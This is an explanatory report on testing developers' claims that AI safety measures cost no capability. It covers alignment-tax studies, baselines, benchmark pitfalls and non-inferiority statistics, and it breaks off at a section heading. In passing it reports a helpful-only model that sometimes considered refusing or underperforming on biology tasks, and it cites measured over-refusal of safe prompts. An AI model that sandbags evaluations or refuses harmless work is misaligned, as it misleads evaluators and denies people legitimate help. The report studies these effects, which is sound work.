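# How outsiders can verify a developer's claim that a safety measure costs no capability

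## What does a developer claim when it says a safety measure costs nothing?

In this report, a safety measure is anything a developer adds to make an AI model safer, such as further training, a filter on users' requests or the model's answers, or a switch that sends risky requests to a weaker model. Developers often say that such a measure leaves the model's performance unchanged, which this report calls a no-cost claim. Customers rely on no-cost claims when they choose a model, and legislators may rely on them when they decide whether to make a measure compulsory. But the developer usually holds most of the evidence, so the academics, testing firms and government institutes that want to check the claim have less to work with.

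### How safety measures can lower performance

Safety training changes the model itself. A language model (a program that produces text, code or commands in answer to a request) consists of weights, a very large set of numbers determined by training. The developer first trains the model to predict text, then trains it further to behave well, for example to refuse help with weapons. Every task uses the same weights, so teaching the model to refuse can also make it worse at translation or arithmetic. How much worse has to be measured. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing language models, reviews studies that traced some refusal behaviour to small, localised components in particular model families. That would fit with safety training leaving most of the model unchanged, but *EvalSafetyGap* adds that these studies do not show that the components used for reasoning are unchanged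 in general.

A filter is a separate system, often another AI model, that reads the traffic and blocks what looks dangerous, leaving the original model's weights unchanged. It lowers performance when it makes mistakes, especially false positives, which are harmless requests it treats as dangerous. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-step filter on Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request, and a second model judges whatever the probe flags. The check covers everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document that comes with an innocent question can presumably trigger it.

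With a fallback, the service passes a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a fallback in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the release, Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version available only to vetted partners, but different safeguards. Anthropic's launch announcement says the subjects its filters look for include cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests, and the user is notified. The user loses any advantage Fable 5 has over Opus 4.8 on that request, which may be none for a simple question and large for a hard one in virology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same arrangement.

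### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the performance, time or computing power that a developer gives up to make a model safer. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) reported an early measurement of it. Askell and colleagues used a mild safety measure. They either put a text showing how a helpful, honest and harmless assistant behaves in front of each request, or trained the model to act as if that text were there. On coding tests, the small models did worse with the measure, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did better. This is the origin of the idea that large models have no alignment tax, although models of every size did slightly worse on Lambada, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Askell and colleagues also warned that stronger interventions might have a larger tax.

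Within months, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a stronger intervention. The company OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 to follow instructions more closely, and called the result InstructGPT. Contractors ranked the model's answers, and further training made it more likely to give the kind they preferred. Scores then fell on several public benchmarks (standard sets of test items), including SQuAD and DROP, which contain questions about a passage of text; HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can identify the most likely continuation of a description; and a test of French-to-English translation. OpenAI reduced the losses on all the benchmarks by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the new training. The HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP,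 the second version of SQuAD and translation.

Whether InstructGPT had lost capability depended on the tasks tested. On prompts from OpenAI's own customers, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. About 57% of those prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while about 18% asked for classification or question answering, which public benchmarks mostly test. The training also taught the model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of harm avoidance on capability.

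Later work studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Huang and colleagues (2025) for the finding that safety training can disturb those steps, and lists several remedies, including freezing the weights most critical for reasoning. The studies measure different things, and *EvalSafetyGap* concludes from them that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and should not assume a loss.

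### Cost as a difference between two scores

A definition makes the claim easier to handle. Call the model without the safety measure the baseline. Then, for a given task:

cost = baseline score − safeguarded score

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on a fixed set of tests before safety training minus its score after. If the baseline solves 80 of 100 problems and the safeguarded model solves 77, the tax is 3 percentage points. A negative tax means the safety measure raised the score.

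*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that counts any improvement as a tax of zero. This is reasonable for a quantity that training should reduce, but it works badly as a summary of noisy test scores. Suppose a measure has no effect, and luck moves the score up 2 points on five tests and down 2 points on five others. The plain differences average to zero, but setting every gain to zero produces an average tax of 1 point, so an outside tester does better to count gains as negative taxes.

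For a filter with a fallback the cost has a simple structure. Requests that the filter lets through go to the same model as before, so they should lose nothing. If *q* is the share of requests that the filter flags, *b* the baseline's average score on those requests and *w* the weaker model's average score on them, then:

overall cost = *q* × (*b* − *w*)

If the gap between the two models were 20 points, for example, a user whose requests trip the filter 5% of the time would lose 1 point on average, while a biologist using the same product whose requests trip it 90% of the time would lose 18. If the service refuses instead of falling back, *w* is zero and the loss is larger.

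### Five things a testable claim has to name

A claim of "no loss of performance" can be tested only if it specifies the safety measure, the baseline, the tasks, the mix of requests, and the margin, which is the largest loss that would still count as negligible.

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic reports that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback, and that in these sessions Fable 5's performance is "effectively the same" as Mythos 5's. This is very likely true, because both models use the same weights and the claim covers only sessions in which the filters did not step in, so near-equal performance is almost guaranteed. The claim leaves out the sessions in which a customer would notice a loss. The Anthropic system card does cover cases where the filters trigger, and describes Fable 5's scores there as similar to those of Opus 4.8. It describes the rest as "broadly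 comparable", but neither that phrase nor "effectively the same" sets a limit on how large the difference could be.

| Part | In the launch announcement | In a testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Filters with fallback to Opus 4.8 | The filters as they stood on a given date, fallback on |
| Baseline | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 with the same tools and computing effort |
| Tasks | None | Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of jobs done from a computer's command line |
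| Mix of requests | Only sessions without a fallback | Every task in the set; answers from Opus 4.8 count |
| Margin | "Effectively the same" | At most 2 percentage points |

The new claim would be that Fable 5, with the filters of 9 June 2026 and the fallback switched on, solves at most 2 percentage points fewer Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks than Mythos 5 does with the same tools and effort. Every task would count, and answers from Opus 4.8 would be accepted. The 2-point limit is arbitrary, and a buyer with a lot at stake might insist on a smaller one.

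Unlike the original, this claim could turn out false. R&D World (2026) compiled a table from Anthropic's published figures in which Mythos 5 scores 88.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 scores 84.3. The 3.7-point gap exceeds the margin, but one pair of scores is not enough to establish a real difference, because both scores vary by chance. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, the scores are 80.3 and 80.0, and on OSWorld-Verified, which tests the operation of a desktop computer, both models score 85.0. A developer that could choose the tasks after seeing these scores could report either a tie or a loss.

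The rule for scoring fallbacks matters at least as much. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the results page of an outside testing firm, gives the successor model 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 when answers with help from a weaker model count, and 79.03% when those answers count as failures. Neither rule is wrong, since the higher score describes the service a customer gets and the lower one describes Fable 5.1 alone.

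### Costs that are not lost ability

A safety measure can take developer time and extra computing power as well as reduce performance. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI safety happens, counts all three. A measure can take little time and computing power but noticeably reduce performance, or the reverse. According to figures from Ouyang and colleagues, the main training run for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. A filter that reads every request uses computing power each time and may add a short delay, even if it never flags anything. The price to customers need not rise as a result; Anthropic charges the same for Fable 5 as for Mythos 5. Anthropic also keeps all traffic with both models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks. This is a drawback for customers with confidential data,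 and benchmarks don't measure it.

Refusals are harder to classify as a loss of capability, because a model that refuses a task scores zero on it but may have kept all of its ability. Sun and colleagues report the refusal of harmless requests separately from the drop in reasoning, which seems right, since the remedies differ. A developer can loosen a filter in an afternoon, but may need more training to restore an ability that training has damaged. A developer that claims no loss of capability should therefore specify whether it means what the model can do or what the service delivers. Fable 5, for example, has the abilities of Mythos 5 but does not deliver them on most biology and chemistry questions.

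### Reasons to shade the claim either way

Developers have a commercial reason to understate how much a safety measure weakens a model, because customers will pay less for a model they think is weaker. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic restricted its first Mythos model to a handful of organisations because it judged no existing safeguards sufficient, then put a model of that class on general sale less than three months later. New safeguards made the sale possible. Anthropic's announcement does admit that the filters are stricter than would be ideal and will frustrate some users.

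Researchers who propose a new safety method have a similar incentive, because a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption", as Ouyang and colleagues write. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which proposes adding synthetic text to a model's early training data to improve its later behaviour, makes the same point about adoption and describes its own effect on general capabilities as "marginal". Sun and colleagues write of "effectively eliminating the safety tax". At each training step, their method compares the direction in which safety training would move the weights with the direction that would improve reasoning, and removes any part of the first that works against the second. The guarantee is first-order, meaning that it ignores effects that are negligible only when the steps are small, and it covers only the reasoning problems sampled during training, not other abilities such as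 translation.

A company can also gain by overstating a capability loss. For example, a company that opposes a proposed law requiring a filter benefits if legislators believe the filter ruins the product. Under the formula for fallbacks, the company could easily make the loss look severe by testing on requests that the filter flags often and counting every fallback as a failure. A claim of a large loss therefore has to name the same five things and deserves the same checking.

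### What outsiders can reach

How much outsiders can check depends on their access. Anyone can pay for the public service, send it requests and score the answers. For Fable 5, this tests only the safeguarded model and gives no baseline for comparison, because the public cannot switch the filters off. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or routed them to Opus 4.8. Public access can also stop with little warning. Anthropic suspended both models after the launch and restored them later.

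A developer can give people it selects more access than this. The Anthropic system card reports outside tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic also announced a programme that would give some biomedical researchers Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry filters removed and the cybersecurity filters still in place. The programme is meant for research, but a tester could compare that version with the ordinary Fable 5 to isolate how much capability the biology and chemistry filters remove. The drawback of all such access is that the developer decides who gets it and for how long.

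Outsiders can check the most when they have a model's weights from both before and after safety training. They can run the two versions on any test, as many times as their budget permits, and train them further to see what the models can do. Some developers publish their weights, and much of the academic work on the alignment tax relies on such models. For a product like Fable 5, though, even the weights would not be enough, because the filters and the fallback are separate systems that run on the developer's servers.

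## What should the safeguarded model be compared with, and on which tasks?

The capability lost to a safety measure is calculated as the difference between two scores, so whoever chooses the baseline decides what that difference measures. A tester can compare the safeguarded model with the same model with its safety filter off, a version from before safety training, a copy given the same amount of training on neutral data, the previous release, or an unrelated model. The last two are the easiest for outsiders to obtain but the least informative.

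### The same weights with the filter off

The best baseline for a filter is the same model without the filter. The two configurations, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share every weight, so any difference between their results comes from the filter, from what happens after it flags a request, or from chance.

What happens after the filter flags a request depends on the product. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's apps fall back to Opus 4.8 automatically. In the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, the service blocks the request and returns a reason unless the software's developer has switched the fallback on. The same filter can therefore reduce capability by different amounts, because a tester on the API's default settings records a failure where an app user gets an answer from Opus 4.8.

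This baseline also cannot be used to measure any capability lost to safety training. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both went through that training, so any such loss would lower both scores and not appear in the difference between them.

### The version before safety training

To measure how much capability safety training removes, a tester can compare the finished model with a copy saved before that training began. This works only if nothing else changed between the two versions, which was not the case with InstructGPT. Any other training can hide a loss. If other training raises a maths score by 5 points and safety training lowers it by 3, the comparison shows a gain of 2.

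A similar baseline is the helpful-only model, an internal version trained to comply with requests but given no training to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic used one to assess the chemical and biological risks of Mythos 5, since a model that refuses dangerous questions would look safer than its knowledge warrants. Experts probing for dangerous help and one set of automated tests used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Another set of automated tests, on which refusals were not a problem, used the final Mythos 5. Anthropic says in a system card footnote that it did not directly compare the two versions' performance, but expects their risk-relevant capabilities "to have been broadly similar".

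That may well be right, and a rough match is probably good enough for judging danger. But an outsider would need a direct comparison to learn how much capability refusal training removes, and the automated tests for one already existed. The comparison would still have been imperfect, because the helpful-only model came from an earlier point in training, so a gap could have come from the later training. That model also sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, which would have made the baseline look weaker than it was.

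### A twin with the same amount of training

A developer can avoid the problem of extra training by comparing the safeguarded model with a twin, which is trained from the same starting point with the same computing power but without the safety data. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pair at OpenAI. Both models went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. The baseline trained entirely on OpenAI's standard mix of tasks. For the other model, the researchers replaced 5% of that mix with conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They then compared the two models on four capability tests.

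| Test | Baseline | With beneficial training | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (+2.2 to +7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (+4.8 to +9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to +5.9) |

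Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of capability degradation. The table supports a stronger conclusion for science and software, because the whole interval lies above zero. The evidence is weaker for instruction following, where the interval extends to a loss of 3.5 points. A buyer who would tolerate a loss of at most 2 points could not accept the claim of no capability loss on that test. None of the four tests measures refusals in everyday chat, which rose from 1.5% to 2.7% of conversations.

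The twin's training data also matters. If a developer fills the twin's extra 5% with useless text, the safeguarded model can match it more easily. OpenAI's choice made the comparison demanding, because giving up 5% of a good training mix could by itself have reduced the safeguarded model's capability.

The researchers also trained a second twin on the same conversations as the beneficial model, but rewarded it for generic helpfulness. It showed no significant improvement over the baseline on ten tests of alignment and health advice, which suggests that the safety gains came from the rewards and not from the conversations alone. The capability table omits this twin, so it is unclear whether the 7-point gain in software engineering came from the rewards or the conversations. In another experiment on resistance to harmful retraining, Jagadeesh and colleagues used a copy of the model from before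 reinforcement learning as the baseline. They acknowledge that this result cannot separate the effect of their method from that of reinforcement learning in general.

Two models that differ only in the safety measure can also score differently by chance. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained one small model eight times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and the final scores on one task ranged from 48.8% to 76.9%. OpenAI appears to have trained only one model with the safety measure and one without it. A confidence interval that reflects only the choice of test questions omits this variation. Training several pairs would measure it, but that is expensive for a large model.

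Outsiders can train small open models themselves, with and without a safeguard, and compare the results. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) compares LoRA, which adapts a model by training a small set of added weights, with SafeLoRA, which then adjusts those weights to preserve the model's safety training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.5% with plain LoRA. With SafeLoRA, it scored 67.8% when the researchers picked the most accurate of the trained versions and 49.7% when they picked the safest, a drop of 0.7 points or almost 19. Qwen-3-4B scored 5 or 6 points higher with SafeLoRA under either choice. Anyone who claims that SafeLoRA doesn't reduce capability therefore has to specify the model and the rule for choosing the settings.

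### Earlier releases and unrelated models

The previous release is usually easy to get, but it may differ from the new one in size, data and training, and it had safety measures of its own. Suppose the new model would score 10 points higher than the old one without its safety measure, and the measure lowers its score by 4. The developer can truthfully report a gain of 6 points, which is what a customer deciding whether to upgrade wants to know, but that gain does not show that the measure left capability intact.

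Evaluators can compare both the baseline and the safeguarded model with the same unrelated reference model. For each request, a judge picks the better of two answers, one from the reference model and one from the model under test. If the reference model is weak, both models beat it almost every time, so a real gap between them barely shows in their win rates. The reference model was misleading in the evaluations of StruQ and SecAlign, two defences against instructions hidden in documents, as a later section describes.

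Developers also tend to take scores for other companies' models from tests they did not run themselves. Anthropic, for example, writes that the competitor scores in its system card generally come from the competitors' own publications or public leaderboards.

### Keeping the test conditions the same

Small differences in how a tester runs a benchmark can outweigh the effect of a safety measure. A clear example comes from research on compression, which shrinks a model to make it cheaper to run and can lead to similar claims that no capability is lost. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) scored one set of GSM8K answers from a small model under two rules for finding the final number in the text. The model scored 0.232 under the strict rule and 0.566 under the flexible one. The strict rule rejected 617 of 1,000 answers, 336 of which were correct, often because the model had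 written a dollar sign before the number.

If a developer scored the baseline with the flexible rule and an outsider scored the safeguarded model with the strict one, the safeguarded model would come out 33 points lower even if it were identical to the baseline.

Prompt formatting also affects scores. Singh found that moving the worked examples from the question into separate conversation turns lowered the score on 200 GSM8K problems from 57.5% to 51.5%. Removing the chat template, the markers that identify each speaker, lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points but raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 4.5. So a tester cannot correct for mismatched settings by adding a fixed number of points. These results come from an exploratory study of one small model, and larger models may be less sensitive.

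Using the same scoring rule for both models is necessary but may not be enough, because training can change a model's style without changing its knowledge. Partway through Yuan's training runs, the model began to write section names in company filings differently, for example "1" instead of the expected "Item 1". Its average accuracy was 61.6% under a strict comparison, but 98.8% when Yuan accepted both forms. Safety training often changes how a model phrases things, so the scoring rule has to accept a correct answer in either model's style, and the tester should choose the rule before seeing the scores.

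Both models also need the same tools, time limit and number of attempts, and the same rule for setting computing effort. A tester can run both at one shared effort setting or each at its best setting. The best setting is not always the highest. Anthropic corrected its system card to say that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, one of its tests of professional work, at "high" effort rather than "max".

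### How an average hides a large loss

The fallback formula from the previous section is a case of a more general one:

overall loss = share of requests affected × average loss on those requests

If a safety measure affects 1% of requests and lowers the score on them by 50 points, the overall loss is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 points, well within a 2-point margin. In a test of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, the measure would affect about ten and turn about five successes into failures, few enough to be mistaken for noise. A tester who collected 100 of the affected requests would see about fifty such failures. It therefore makes sense to estimate and report the share of requests affected and the loss on them separately.

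Outsiders can do much of this comparison for Fable 5. The API's reply shows when the service has blocked a request and gives the category, so outsiders can measure how often the filters flag their requests. They can also send the flagged requests to Opus 4.8 to see how good a fallback answer is. But they don't have Mythos 5's score on the same requests.

Safety training gives no such signal. Any request might be affected, and the tester has to guess where to look.

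### Tests that are too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic study of this problem. A saturated benchmark can hide a loss of capability, as averages can. On a test of 500 problems, for example, 480 might be so easy that both models always solve them. The baseline solves ten of the 20 hard problems, for a total of 98%. If the safety measure halves the model's success on the hard problems, from ten to five, the total falls by only one point, to 97%.

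A loss can still show on an easy test if it affects easy problems. On one of Yuan's tasks, the score started at 98.75% and fell by 3.5 points. A drop on a saturated test therefore deserves attention, but an unchanged score is only weak evidence that the safety measure preserves capability. Similar scores are also weak evidence when both models score near zero, because the baseline score has almost no room to fall. The most useful problems are the ones the baseline solves some of the time.

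### Tasks where a loss is likely

Harmless requests that look dangerous are a good place to start, because a filter or a refusal habit is most likely to go wrong on them. XSTest, a public set of prompts, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a model that, after further training on ordinary data, refused 100% of harmful prompts but also refused 15.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2.8%. The safety tests that Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran used only the unsafe prompts, so they could not have detected this increase.

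The comparison should include long tasks because small losses add up over many steps. Suppose a task has 100 independent steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that succeeds at each step 99.5% of the time finishes about 61% of such tasks. If a safety measure lowers that rate to 99%, the model finishes about 37%. The completion rate falls by about 24 percentage points, though a benchmark of single questions would show a loss of only half a point. The same arithmetic applies to a filter that wrongly flags one step in 200, if a blocked step ends the task. Real agents can recover from some mistakes and flags tend to cluster by topic, so the true effect is probably smaller, but a test of short questions can't measure it.

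A loss in capability can fall almost entirely on small groups of users. Fable 5, for example, has a filter against work that would speed up the development of rival frontier models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train very large models. Anthropic writes that the filter "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". Even if that is true, chip designers could still be affected. A general benchmark would contain few or no chip-design questions, so the tester has to get them from people who do that work. The tester also needs questions from biologists and security engineers, especially since Anthropic says it put the coverage of its filters ahead of their precision in order to launch sooner.

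A test that marks one answer per question right or wrong would miss some losses. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that alignment training makes a model's answers to the same question more alike. This matters to people who ask a question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of doubt. The effect depended on the training recipe. One model gave answers that all meant the same thing on 0.5% of questions, and another did so on 4.0%.

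### Why losses fall unevenly

Yuan's experiment shows how uneven the losses from one round of training can be. It used preference training, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. Most of the pairs favoured long analytical answers over shortened ones. Afterwards, averaged over eight runs, accuracy had fallen by 0.55 points at pulling facts out of company filings, 3.5 points at writing commands for a software tool, and 30 points at sorting questions into five categories by answering with only a label. A tester who ran only the first task would have found almost no loss, and the average loss of about 11 points is not close to the loss on any of the three tasks. The training was not safety training and the model was small, so the numbers do not carry over to a product like Fable 5.

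*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of which tasks will suffer, which would be useful to know in advance. At each stage of processing text, a model holds a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving this point in one direction makes the model's behaviour safer, and that each task has a direction that raises its score fastest. Safety training moves the point a limited distance, *B*, and its effect on a task's score depends on the angle α between the task's direction and the safety direction.

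At 90 degrees, training can go straight towards safety without touching the task. At 120 degrees, going straight towards safety gains *B* units of safety and changes the task by *B* × cos 120°, a loss of half a unit for every unit gained. Training can also take a detour. If Δ*S* is the gain in safety and Δ*C* the change in capability, the best available trade is:

Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − Δ*C*²)

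Setting Δ*C* to zero gives the safety available without losing capability, which is *B* sin α. At 120 degrees that is 87% of the maximum, so a developer who accepts slightly less safety could avoid the loss on that task.

Young measures the overlap between a task and safety with a tax rate, τ = cos² α, where α is the angle between the task and safety directions, and predicts that tasks with a higher τ will lose more. But squaring removes the sign. Under the theory's definitions, a task at 60 degrees to the safety direction should improve when training moves straight along that direction, and a task at 120 degrees should get worse, yet both have the same τ. So τ measures how strongly a task is tied to safety, but a tester would need the angle itself to tell a loss from a gain.

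A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for even unrelated features cannot all be at right angles. The theory also predicts that this accidental overlap should shrink as models grow. Overlap that comes from the subject matter should remain, because knowing how to make a useful chemical and knowing how to make a dangerous one are partly the same knowledge. Young expects the capability loss to fade in larger models for arithmetic and translation, but to persist for chemistry and persuasive writing.

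None of this has much experimental support yet. Young reports no experiments and notes that the earlier findings that fit the theory would also fit many others, so they are not evidence for it. Yuan suggests that the three uneven losses may be an example of what the theory describes, but did not measure any angles and calls the link untested beyond those tasks. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found no separate set of directions for safety in models' weights. This is a reason for caution about simple geometric explanations, but it does not directly test Young's theory, which concerns directions in the model's internal activity rather than its weights.

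Someone who holds a model's weights could test the theory by measuring the angles before safety training, using them to rank a few dozen tasks by how much performance should drop, and comparing that ranking with the results after training. Outsiders cannot measure the angles in a closed model. They can use the theory as a reason to add chemistry and persuasive writing to the test, but not yet as a reason to leave out arithmetic.

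## How many test items does it take to rule out a small loss?

Suppose a tester runs a baseline and a safeguarded model on the same 200 items. The baseline alone solves 12 items, the safeguarded model alone solves 6, and both succeed or both fail on the other 182. The safeguarded model therefore solves 6 fewer items, a loss of 3 percentage points. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 24% of the time. That is far above the 5% threshold of an ordinary significance test, so the developer can truthfully report "no significant loss of capability". But the same results are compatible with a loss of 6 points.

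### Why a non-significant result proves little

A significance test assumes that the two models are equal and rejects that assumption only if the data strongly contradict it. A test with few items rarely provides such strong evidence, so a developer who wanted to find no significant loss could get that result by testing less. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, makes this point about medical research, where people also tend to conclude that two treatments are the same because a test found no significant difference.

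Statistical power is the chance that a test will support the claim being tested when that claim is true. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that language researchers often fell short of this. They estimated that on SST-2, a benchmark of 1,821 items, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1 point to have an 80% chance of a significant result. Papers had claimed improvements on SST-2 that averaged 0.57 points.

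Low power also tends to exaggerate the significant differences a test finds, because only large gaps are significant in a small test. If a critic reports a significant 12-point loss from 50 items, the loss may well be real but is probably smaller than 12 points.

### Testing against a margin

A non-inferiority test shifts the burden of proof to the developer. It assumes that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the developer has to collect enough data to reject that assumption.

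The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the loss, a range built so that it contains the true loss in 90% of repeated tests. The safeguarded model passes if the upper end of this interval is below the margin. In the 200-item example, the interval runs from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 6.5 points, so the model fails with a 2-point margin. The true loss lies above the upper end in 5% of tests, so a model whose loss equals the margin has a 5% chance of wrongly passing.

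An equivalence test uses both ends of the interval, which has to lie entirely between a gain of 2 points and a loss of 2 points. The usual procedure is TOST ("two one-sided tests"), which amounts to one test against each limit.

It may help to picture the interval as a bar on a horizontal line, with zero in the middle, gains to the left and losses to the right. Two posts mark a 2-point gain and a 2-point loss.

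| 90% interval for the loss, in points | Position of the bar | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 to +1.2 | Across zero, between the posts | Shown | Shown |
| −3.5 to −0.5 | Left of zero, past the left post | Shown | Not shown |
| +0.4 to +1.6 | Right of zero, before the right post | Shown | Shown |
| −1.0 to +3.0 | Across zero and the right post | Not shown | Not shown |
| +2.3 to +4.1 | Past the right post | Loss exceeds the margin | Not equivalent |

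The bar from 0.4 to 1.6 shows a real loss that still passes both tests. This happens with large test sets. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found a detectable difference between the two languages for four models, but none of the differences exceeded 4.8 points, and the margin was 10. A developer with such a result can say that the loss is smaller than the margin, but not that there is no loss.

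A non-inferiority test is normally the right one for a claim of no capability loss, since few customers would object to a gain. An equivalence test matters when an error in either direction would do harm. For example, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only model to judge how dangerous Mythos 5's knowledge was. The estimate would have been too low if the earlier model had been weaker than Mythos 5, and too high if it had been stronger.

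### Where the margin comes from

Drug regulators have worked on the choice of margin for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), starts from how much the existing drug achieves. Suppose past trials show that it cures 20 more patients in every 100 than a placebo does. A new drug that cures 20 fewer than the existing one would then be no better than a placebo, so 20 is the largest defensible margin. Trials normally use a smaller margin to preserve part of the existing drug's benefit. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) gives 50% and 75% as examples of how much to preserve, which would make the margin 10 or 5.

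For an AI customer, the closest equivalent to a placebo is the model they would otherwise use. If an expensive model solves 8 percentage points more of a customer's tasks than a cheap one, a safety measure that loses all 8 points removes the reason to pay for the expensive model. Requiring the measure to preserve at least three quarters of that lead sets the margin at 2 points. How much of the lead to preserve is a judgement about value.

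AI researchers have tended to set margins differently. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, because that was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. This method is a sensible guide to what raters can notice, but it is less useful for deciding how much loss a customer should accept, because a loss too small for two raters to agree on can still add up over a million translations.

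The tester has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever margin gives the conclusion they want. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI maths tutoring, compared six conditions in pairs, with 530 dialogues in each condition. Only 3 of the 15 pairs were equivalent at a 5-point margin, but all 15 were at a 10-point margin.

Drug trials also show how a series of passes can hide a large loss. If each new drug is compared only with the one before, and each is slightly worse, the last may be no better than a placebo. Schumi and Wittes call this "biocreep". Similarly, a model could lose almost 10 points over five successive safety measures that each pass at a 2-point margin. To catch this, the tester has to compare each new version with the original baseline.

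Careless testing helps a model pass by hiding a real loss. If a faulty scoring program marked half of all answers at random, a true loss of 4 points would appear as a loss of about 2. This fault would hinder a researcher trying to show a difference, but it helps a developer trying to show that any loss is small. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency therefore expects researchers to assess whether their trial could have detected a difference. The most direct check is to add a placebo group, which is often unethical with sick patients. AI testers can avoid this problem by running the same items on a model known to be weaker. If the test barely separates that model from the baseline, a tie between the baseline and the safeguarded model is weak evidence that the safety measure causes no loss.

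### The sample size for a paired comparison

In a paired comparison, the baseline model and the safeguarded model answer the same items. An item scores +1 if only the baseline model solves it, −1 if only the safeguarded model does, and 0 if both or neither do. The measured loss is the average of these scores.

If the true loss is zero, +1 and −1 are equally likely, so the variance of one item's value is the share of items whose value is not 0. That share is the discordance rate, *d*. With *n* items, the standard error of the measured loss (the typical size of its chance error) is therefore √(*d*/*n*).

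To pass, the measured loss has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below the margin, *m*. The measured loss also varies from test to test. When the true loss is zero, it stays below 0.842 standard errors in 80% of tests. So the test has 80% power when the margin is as wide as both distances together:

*m* = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(*d*/*n*)

Solving for the number of items gives:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*²

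Singh applied this formula to discordance rates observed between compressed models and their originals. On MMLU the typical rate was 14%, so a 2-point margin requires 2,164 items. A 1-point margin requires 8,656, because halving the margin quadruples the number, and a 3-point margin requires 962.

A tester with a fixed number of items can solve the formula for the margin instead. With 500 items and 5% discordance, the smallest loss that the test can rule out with 80% power is about 2.5 points. At 14% discordance, it is about 4.2 points. A 500-item test is therefore very unlikely to support a developer's claim that the loss is below 1 point.

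All these numbers are based on a true loss of zero. If the safety measure actually lowers the score by 1 point, that is only 1 point short of the 2-point margin, and the tester needs about 8,650 MMLU items to show that the loss is acceptable. If the measure raises the score by 1 point, about 960 items are enough. Assuming a true loss of zero is therefore optimistic when there is any reason to expect a small loss.

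The drug regulators FDA and EMA also apply a stricter error standard, a 95% interval. This cuts the risk of wrongly passing a model whose true loss equals the margin from 5% to 2.5%. It also replaces 1.645 with 1.96 in the calculation, which raises the number of MMLU items needed to rule out a 2-point loss from 2,164 to about 2,750.

### A correction for two-sided equivalence

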